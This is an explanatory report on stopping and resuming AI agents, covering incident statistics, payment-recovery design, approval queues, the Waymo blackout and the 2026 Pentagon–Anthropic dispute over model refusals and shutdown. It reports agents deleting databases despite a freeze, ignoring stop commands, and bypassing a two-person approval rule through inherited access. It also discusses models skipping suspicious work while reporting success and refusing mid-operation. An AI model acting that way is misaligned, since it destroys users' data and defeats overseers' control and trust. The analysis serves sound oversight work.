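| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | A coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | A coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
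| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 | An agent kept deleting emails while its user sent stop commands from her phone |
| Nobody could undo or repair the damage | 42 | An agent meant to clear one project's temporary files deleted an entire drive partition |

One incident can appear in several rows, so the numbers can't be added to get a total. Like Perez's figures, they cover only reported incidents. Still, in 54 of the 60 cases where there was no time to intervene, the agent was working largely by itself, as one would expect when it can take many steps between human checks.

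The woman whose emails were being deleted works on AI alignment at Meta. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had deleted more than 200 messages. In other cases too, people regained control from outside the agent's interface. In one, police entered a flat and unplugged a smart speaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that users have few controls between letting an agent run and switching it off.

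Written orders are weak limits because a model treats "make no changes" as one more instruction to weigh against the others, whereas it cannot get around a missing permission. Approval rules can fail in a similar way. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but its Kiro agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule, taking a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An agent should therefore have its own account, without the rights of the person who started it.

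Whether people can undo an agent's action depends on what it leaves intact. Deleted files can be restored from a recycle bin or a backup, unless the agent deletes those too. Effects on other people are harder to reverse. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore that member's place. If an agent did the same on a public housing list, the next family might already have moved into the home.

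### Stopping after 6,000 of 10,000 payments

Suppose a government uses an agent to pay emergency grants of 500 to each of 10,000 households after a flood. The agent stops after 6,000 payments. Before anyone can resume or reverse the work, they have to find out which households it has paid.

The agent should make one log entry before it sends each payment order and another when the bank confirms the order. If it stops between the two, the log will have the first entry but not the second. Only the bank can say whether the money moved, so an official should ask it about those few cases. The log must be kept where the agent cannot delete it.

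A checkpoint is a saved record of progress that lets the software restart from that point. If the agent saves one after every 1,000 payments and stops just before saving the sixth, it will restart after payment 5,000 and pay 1,000 households a second time, at a cost of 500,000. More frequent checkpoints reduce the possible loss but cannot eliminate it, because the agent can always crash between making a payment and recording it.

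To prevent double payment, each order carries a unique code, called an idempotency key, and the payment system ignores a second order with the same code. Restarting from payment 5,000 then repeats no payments. The code must come from something fixed in the grant, such as its case number, because a new code for each attempt would make a repeated payment look like a new one. Some payment services delete old codes after a while, so an official who resumes the work weeks later should first compare the log with the bank's records.

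*Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes how to split a long database operation into smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each with a **compensating transaction**, *C*, that undoes its effect. If the operation fails after *T*ⱼ, the system can run the compensating transactions in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ to *C*₁. With suitable save points, it can instead complete the remaining transactions.

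A compensating transaction does not undo every effect of the original. Cancelling a flight reservation frees the seat, but someone may already have booked a later flight because the first one looked full. For a grant, the compensating transaction is a demand for repayment. A household that has already bought beds may be unable to repay, so trying to reverse all 6,000 payments would recover less than the 3 million paid and would harm the people the grants were for.

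Products that advertise "rollback" may not help here. In *enclawed*, Metere (2026) describes his consultancy's software for AI assistants, which can pause and resume each agent and keeps a memory buffer for rolling back actions. Such a buffer can restore a changed file but cannot retrieve money from someone else's bank account.

What the official should do next depends on why the agent stopped:

| Reason for the stop | The 4,000 unpaid grants | The 6,000 paid grants |
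|---|---|---|
| An approval did not arrive | Find someone with authority to decide, then resume | Leave them |
| The server crashed | Check unconfirmed payments with the bank, then resume | Leave them |
| The model declined because many claims name the same few bank accounts | Pay the households outside the pattern and check the rest | Look for the same pattern and reclaim only proven fraud |

In the last case, suppose 3% of the unpaid claims are fraudulent. Paying all 4,000 would lose 60,000 to fraud. If each day without the grant costs a genuine household 20, holding all the claims costs genuine households 77,600 a day, so after about 19 hours the delay has cost more than the fraud would have. Paying the households outside the pattern avoids most of both losses.

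### When requests arrive faster than answers

An approval gate can work only as fast as the officials who answer the requests. If agents send 120 requests an hour and officials can answer 100, the queue grows by 20 an hour. After three hours, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 36 minutes. If the agents then send only 80 an hour, the officials need another three hours to clear the backlog.

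Requests can also queue when the officials are fast enough on average, because some arrive close together and some take longer to answer. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random handling times, the average wait in hours is

λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

where λ is the number of requests an hour and μ is the number the officials can answer. With a capacity of 100, the average wait is about 5 minutes at 90 requests an hour, 11 minutes at 95 and 59 minutes at 99. An office that staffs its approval desk for nearly full use will therefore have long waits even on ordinary days.

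A timeout changes the effect of the backlog. Suppose requests expire after 30 minutes. At 120 requests an hour, the wait reaches that limit after two and a half hours, after which about one request in six expires unanswered. If expired requests count as refused, a sixth of the work stops. If they count as approved, a sixth of the actions go ahead unread, and someone who wants a bad request to get through can flood the queue. If the agents resubmit expired requests, the load keeps rising.

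On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused a surge in these requests, which created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

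Other accounts support this explanation, though none is a full independent check. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A Waymo director testified that the cars coped early in the blackout but struggled as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which is consistent with a growing queue.

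Waymo and San Francisco disagree more about how much harm the stalled cars caused. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company told its state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". In its own filing, the city reported three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response, and long waits for emergency dispatchers trying to reach Waymo. The dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and at least once emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

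City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). That count could include the same car more than once, and 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waiting half a minute is safe for one uncertain car on a quiet street, but not when hundreds of cars are waiting at junctions and a fire engine is behind one of them. Some stalled taxis also blocked others, so clearing the streets might require releasing particular cars first, as Stanford CIS pointed out. Remote workers who answered requests in order of arrival might have spent their time on cars that were still blocked.

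The fallback was also weak, because it relied on first responders to move disabled cars, and they have more urgent work in a blackout. After a hearing in March 2026, the county transportation authority, SFCTA, recorded that city officials and Waymo agreed they rely too heavily on first responders for this.

During the outage, Waymo eventually suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. A parked car can stay where it is without anyone's approval, so pulling over where there is room would also be a reasonable default after a minute or two without an answer. The company has since begun giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue, but the cars will also decide more of the doubtful cases on their own.

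A public office's agents could all raise the same question at once, for example on the morning after benefit rules change. An official should then be able to answer it once for all of them. The office should also test its approval desk with as many agents as it plans to run, since a trial with ten would not show whether the desk can handle requests from all of them at once.

### What developers tell models about stopping

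A model can also decide for itself to stop. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants them to behave and is used in their training. It says Claude should raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it partway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. Because waiting for a person slows long unsupervised work, it also says Claude should look for ways to ask its question and continue with reversible work in the meantime. It describes the moment just before a destructive action as the best time to wait for confirmation.

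OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, relies more on limits that people set at the start. An agent that works with little supervision should have an agreed scope that sets the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must ask. The scope also needs a shutdown timer, a time or condition at which the agent must stop unless someone renews its permission. This keeps a forgotten agent from running indefinitely. But a timer that ran out after the grid company's sixth step would leave the line overloaded, so the timer should expire only at points where the operation can safely pause.

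Raising concerns early works well if the model can see the whole task beforehand, as it can with a twelve-step switching plan, but often it cannot. The grant agent might find the suspicious bank accounts only after thousands of payments, when there are enough claims to show a pattern. It would then be wrong to keep paying just because it had begun.

A strong reluctance to stop midway would also help people who want to misuse a model. They could begin with harmless steps and reveal the objectionable one last, when stopping seems most harmful. The model therefore has to weigh the damage from an unfinished task against the damage from its next step, rather than continue just because it has started.

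Sometimes the model can finish the current step, bring the operation to a stable point and then decline the rest. The grant agent, for example, could wait for the bank to confirm its last payment, record the payment and stop. If the model objects to the step that would make the operation stable, the fallback has to take over.

Khan was not studying refusals, but one of his results suggests how unpredictable a model can be about finishing a task. In a task that involved a cancellation, Claude looked up the information it needed, then carried out the final action in 80 of 100 runs and replied without doing so in the other 20. Khan considers the caution useful but points out that nothing enforces it. The task was artificial and the tools gave prepared answers, so the 20% may not apply to real work. But an agency could easily miss such behaviour in a handful of trial runs.

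An agency can test its own agent more directly by simulating the grant programme and revealing the same evidence of fraud before the first payment, after 6,000 payments or just before the last one. It should run each version many times and record whether the model stops, whether it accurately reports what it has done, and whether it quietly skips the suspicious claims and reports success. Skipped claims would be the hardest to notice because the run would look complete.

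The agency can also ask the model before the work starts which findings would make it stop. The answer gives officials a list of situations to prepare for, though it is not a reliable forecast. If the model does stop, it should hand over the same record as after a crash, along with its reason, so that officials can judge whether the 6,000 completed payments have the same problem.

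## The Pentagon and Claude: fear of a refusal during an operation

If an AI agent paying out grants refuses partway through, officials usually have hours or days to find another way to pay. In 2026, US defence officials argued that a military operation might not allow that much time if Anthropic's Claude stopped working, and that Anthropic might deliberately stop it. The dispute that followed was partly about who controls whether a model stops: the commander using it, the company that made it, or the government that can order either to switch it off.

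### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The fullest public account of the arrangement is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in a lawsuit brought by Anthropic. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

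In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

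Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and signed it on March 3.

### What officials feared and how Anthropic answered

The Pentagon's reasons were in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone had crossed its limits. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

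Michael explained the second claim in a court declaration on March 24. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. This would be a hold-for-approval process in which a private company gives the approval.

Lin described the call as part of an offer to permit exceptions, which would have been looser than a flat ban. But it could still have been worse for a commander. Under a flat ban, planners know to prepare another method. If an exception is possible, they may count on getting one and learn only during the operation that the answer is no. There is time for a call during a month-long intelligence project, but not when a ship has 90 seconds to stop a missile. Neither Michael's account nor Lin's order covers what would have happened if nobody at Anthropic answered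 the phone.

Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector business. They said that a model deployed on Pentagon systems doesn't change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what the Pentagon asks it. To update Claude, Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

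The government presented no evidence against any of this. Michael said in a March 17 declaration that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration a week later did not repeat the claim. The department's lawyers eventually wrote that the department was worried about future versions that Anthropic might secretly have altered, and that real-time access to the model was not its "true concern".

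Amodei wrote publicly on February 26 that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed this because an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role in one. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop Claude's use in the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

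### Four ways the work could stop

A contract, a remote shutdown, a trained refusal and a new version of Claude can each interrupt an operation, and a different person could restart the work in each case. The two sides often discussed "control" of Claude as if it were a single power.

| Cause of the stop | Who decides to stop | What the Pentagon could do during the operation |
|---|---|---|
| A limit in the contract | The commander, by complying with it | Ask for an exception, use another method or breach the contract |
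| A remote shutdown | The supplier or the company hosting the model | Switch to a fallback |
| A refusal that the model learned in training | Nobody at that moment | Reword the request, or give the step to people or another model |
| Changed behaviour in a new version | Whoever trained and approved it, perhaps months earlier | Go back to the previous version |

According to Lin, the two limits on military use were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them through software or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. A commander who crossed a limit would probably have faced a legal dispute afterwards, but the contract itself would not have stopped the software.

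The evidence that Anthropic could not remotely switch off a deployed model came from its own executives, but the government did not challenge it despite having strong reason to. That evidence covers only Anthropic. A technical failure or a decision at the cloud provider hosting the model could presumably still interrupt it, so the Pentagon would need a fallback even if it trusted Anthropic completely.

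Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, so it may refuse a request. The static design does not protect against such refusals. It prevents Anthropic from switching Claude off during an operation, but also from fixing an unwanted refusal. A permanent fix would require a new model, which the Pentagon would have to test and approve. Until then, staff could only change their instructions or do the step without Claude.

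The refusals described in Lin's order happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Claude declined some prompts from CDC staff because the agency was using the general commercial model instead of one adapted for government. The order does not describe the prompts or establish whether the refusals came from training or from the separate safeguards. A plausible explanation is that scientists who study dangerous diseases ask some of the same questions as people who want to spread them.

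Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or was dissatisfied with the fix. The episode is weak evidence that Claude Gov would refuse a military task, since it involved a different model and different users. It is better evidence that an agency can deploy the wrong version and not find out until staff are using it. The fix also required the supplier's help, which might not come in time during an operation.

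The Pentagon's final argument was that Anthropic could build a change into a new model without tests revealing it. This is technically possible, because testers can try only some of the situations in which a model will be used. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and can keep the old one until it is satisfied. Lin therefore saw no emergency that could justify acting against Anthropic before hearing its side.

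A new version can also change by accident, as the UK's flight-planning software did when a rewrite dropped a useful check. A retrained model could start refusing a task that the old one performed, without the supplier intending it. Repeating old tests on each new version would protect against some accidental changes as well as deliberate ones.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth signed two designations on the same day, under different laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one law covers procurement across the federal government, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other law covers only the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in California, along with the orders of February 27.

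On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The military law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering covert acts, not an openly stated contract term. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no notice or chance to respond beforehand. On the last point, she applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the disability benefits case. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

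On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. According to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), he also considered it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to keep it from performing functions the department thought it had paid for.

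The result depended largely on the word "manipulate". The wider law covers technology that someone may manipulate to disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage and malicious code. As RedState explains, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain uses is also manipulation, even if the company does it openly and with "noble intentions". The majority thought both rulings could stand, because the military law requires an adversary and the wider law covers "any person".

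Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The military supply-chain law | The government-wide procurement law |
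| Person it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does an open restriction count as a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | The designation stands |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Lin's decision still blocks the ban at civilian agencies and the order that contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic. On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case remained open in November.

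The appeals court found the Pentagon's fear reasonable, but did not find that a shutdown was likely. The majority's interpretation of "manipulate" may also cover many other suppliers, since any company that trains a model to decline some requests is deliberately changing how it functions. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every large language model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Replacing Claude would therefore remove Anthropic's contractual limits, but the Pentagon would still need a plan for a model that stops during an operation.

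### What "any lawful use" does not cover

Hegseth had already tried to settle the matter through contracts. In a memo on January 9, 2026, he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

Such a clause permits the Pentagon to use the model but does not guarantee that the model will do the task. A supplier could sign it and still deliver a model whose training leads it to decline a lawful task in the middle of an operation. If the Pentagon wants fewer refusals, the contract needs a separate term that lists the tasks, sets a maximum refusal rate in agreed tests and requires the supplier to correct a model that exceeds it.

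A contract term that forbade a model to refuse any lawful task would be hard to meet, because whether a task is lawful can depend on facts the model doesn't have. Reading an American's messages may be legal with a court order and illegal without one, and the order may be in a file the model can't open. A model trained never to hesitate would also help an intruder who had stolen an officer's password. A better term would require the model to state plainly that it is declining and which part of the task it has not done, so that an officer with the file can decide.

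The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the department's contractual rights. No contract term would have removed this last worry. Lin concluded from the lawyers' argument that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. If the Pentagon distrusts a supplier that much, it has to rely on its own tests or a different supplier.

### The withdrawals of February and June

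Users of Anthropic's models lost access twice in 2026, and both times the government gave the order.

| | Civilian agencies, February 27 | The Pentagon, February 27 | Users of two new models, June 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the stop | Trump | Trump and Hegseth | The Commerce Department |
| Who carried it out | The agencies | The Pentagon's own offices | Anthropic |
| Time to prepare | None | About six months | 90 minutes |
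| Likely fallback | Other suppliers' models, or staff | Claude itself during the phase-out | Older Claude models |

Trump announced the ban on a Friday afternoon. The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA) said it would suspend all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI service for federal agencies. The government's personnel office also blocked Claude that day. Over the next week, the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks.

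At least one department looked for a fallback after the model was switched off. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". They should have had a list of both beforehand. An employee who used Claude to draft letters could write them without it, but a program that called Claude automatically might stop without anyone noticing.

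The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, went further and told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI. This stopped the work as well as the use of the model. That might be sensible if nobody could tell which results depended on Claude, but staff could presumably have continued some of the work without it.

Lin's order does not describe harm to the public from these cut-offs. Trade associations told her court that their members' "workflows" were in "disarray". One company that had used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model, so a second supplier was a workable fallback in at least that case. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the ban. The administration then let government staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*,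 an opinion article in National Review.

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days from March 5, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. The lawsuits complicated that schedule, and the Associated Press described the September 25 ruling as allowing the Pentagon to continue the removal.

Anthropic argued in court that it was contradictory to call the company a security risk and also require it to keep supplying Claude for six months. The two positions can be consistent if removing Claude suddenly would be more dangerous than phasing it out. For example, if sudden removal would cause a loss of 50 and sabotage a loss of 1,000, a phase-out is better only if the chance of sabotage during those months is below 5%. The six-month timetable therefore suggests that the Pentagon thought sabotage was unlikely, depended heavily on Claude, or both.

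US forces were at war with Iran during part of the phase-out, but official statements do not establish that they used Claude there. The Fox News headline *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* does not identify the tools. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the judges mention Claude's use in "various military operations" since 2024. They also refer to "an active military conflict" when explaining why courts should not manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers, but they do not say that Claude was involved in the fighting.

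The June order concerned two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic released Fable on June 9 and that three days later the government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, from using it. Everyone eventually lost access to the models, in Fable's case for nearly three weeks.

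In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, argues that the government had no rules for turning off such a model. With rules, Anthropic could have prepared to cut off fewer users, for example by verifying in advance which organisations employed only people who were allowed access. Because Anthropic had no list of these organisations, all users lost access after an order that concerned only some of them.

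Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have depended on it, and most customers could presumably return to an older Claude model. The same order against a model that agencies had used for two years would have done much more damage. A supplier's ability to switch off a model also depends on where the model runs. Anthropic says that it cannot switch off Claude on Pentagon systems, but it switched off two models on its public service within hours. An agency that uses the public service, as the CDC did with the commercial model, should plan for a remote shutdown even if it trusts the supplier.

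### The case for letting a supplier or a model refuse

A supplier may understand its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. In an email on January 15, Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the military's expertise. An engine maker could argue similarly for refusing to certify an engine for a certain altitude. The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because Anthropic objected to surveillance partly on the grounds that Claude might be too effective at it.

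In a brief in the California case, the free speech organisation FIRE (2026) and several other groups argue that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Lin ruled more narrowly that the government may not punish a company for explaining its limits in public. She did not decide that the government must buy a model with those limits.

A model that can refuse may also prevent a disaster, just as a nuclear crew that can refuse to launch might. If a targeting program mistakes a school for the military compound next to it, a model that flags the error and stops could save the children inside.

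However, a soldier who refuses an order can explain why to a commander and answer for it afterwards, and the commander can usually find someone else to carry out a lawful order. But copies of a model are likely to all refuse the same request, so a hundred units might lose the same function at once.

### The case for dependable performance

Thayer (2026) makes the main argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

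This objection is serious even if the supplier has good judgement. Voters can remove the president and Congress can cut off funds, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. Troops who have planned around a system may also have no time to replace it. Still, the objection is mainly about unexpected stops. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms from the start, and a planner who had read them could avoid relying on Claude for the uses they covered.

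An enemy could also exploit a model's refusals, as it can exploit a drone's response to jamming. Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model to sort intercepted messages, and the enemy learns that the model stops when messages look like Americans' private conversations. The enemy could insert fake family conversations about Ohio into its radio traffic. The model might then stop whenever the enemy wanted it to, even though the task was lawful and Anthropic had done nothing.

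If the model were less willing to refuse, an enemy who gained access to it could get more help from it. The unit would do better to have the model set doubtful messages aside and continue with the rest.

### Whether testing, a second supplier or a handover would satisfy both sides

Testing would address part of the Pentagon's concern without taking away Anthropic's right to set limits. The Pentagon already tests each Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks. But testing cannot rule out a refusal. If a model completes 3,000 realistic tasks without a refusal, testers can be about 95% confident that it refuses fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks. At a rate of one in 1,000, an operation with 2,000 requests would still have an 86% chance of at least one refusal.

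That chance would fall below 1% only if the refusal rate were below about one in 200,000. Testers would need roughly 600,000 tasks without a refusal to establish this, and the result would apply only to similar tasks. A real crisis might differ from the tests in ways that make a model more likely to refuse. The Pentagon should therefore use tests to learn which tasks a model tends to refuse, and still plan for refusals.

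A second supplier helps most when the first one withdraws. It would have protected agencies in February and would protect them if Anthropic closed its service. It helps less with trained refusals, because companies may teach their models to avoid the same things. If two models each refuse one task in 100 and their refusals are independent, both refuse the same task once in 10,000. If the second instead refuses half of the tasks the first refuses, both refuse one task in 200, 50 times as often.

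The second model also has to be ready to use. Staff need accounts, security approval and prompts they have tested on that model, because a prompt written for one model may work badly on another. If the Pentagon keeps a second supplier under contract but sends it no work, it may not discover these problems until the operation is under way.

An agreed handover to people covers the refusals that remain. Suppose a unit has three hours to sort 2,000 intercepted messages before it evacuates an embassy, and its two linguists can each check 20 messages an hour. If the model sets aside 40 messages and sorts the rest, the linguists need one hour. If it declines the whole batch, they need 50 hours, so the fallback is useless. Here, a model's ability to decline individual messages rather than the whole batch matters more than its exact refusal rate.

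The contract could also state in advance when a commander may go beyond a limit, much as a robot's operator can authorise certain emergency actions beforehand. A telephone call during the operation would then be unnecessary. Anthropic would give up the chance to judge each case, and the Pentagon would have to describe some of its plans to a supplier.

The Pentagon could require the right to keep running the installed version of a model for a fixed period after a contract ends. Anthropic could probably accept this, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Except in an emergency, the government should likewise give agencies time to list their unfinished work and assign it to people or another system when it orders them to stop using a model.

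None of this would decide whether Claude should take part in autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. If the Pentagon wants a model for those purposes and Anthropic will not supply one, the Pentagon needs a different supplier from the start. That supplier's model could also fail or refuse partway, so the commander would still need the same trained staff and written handover.
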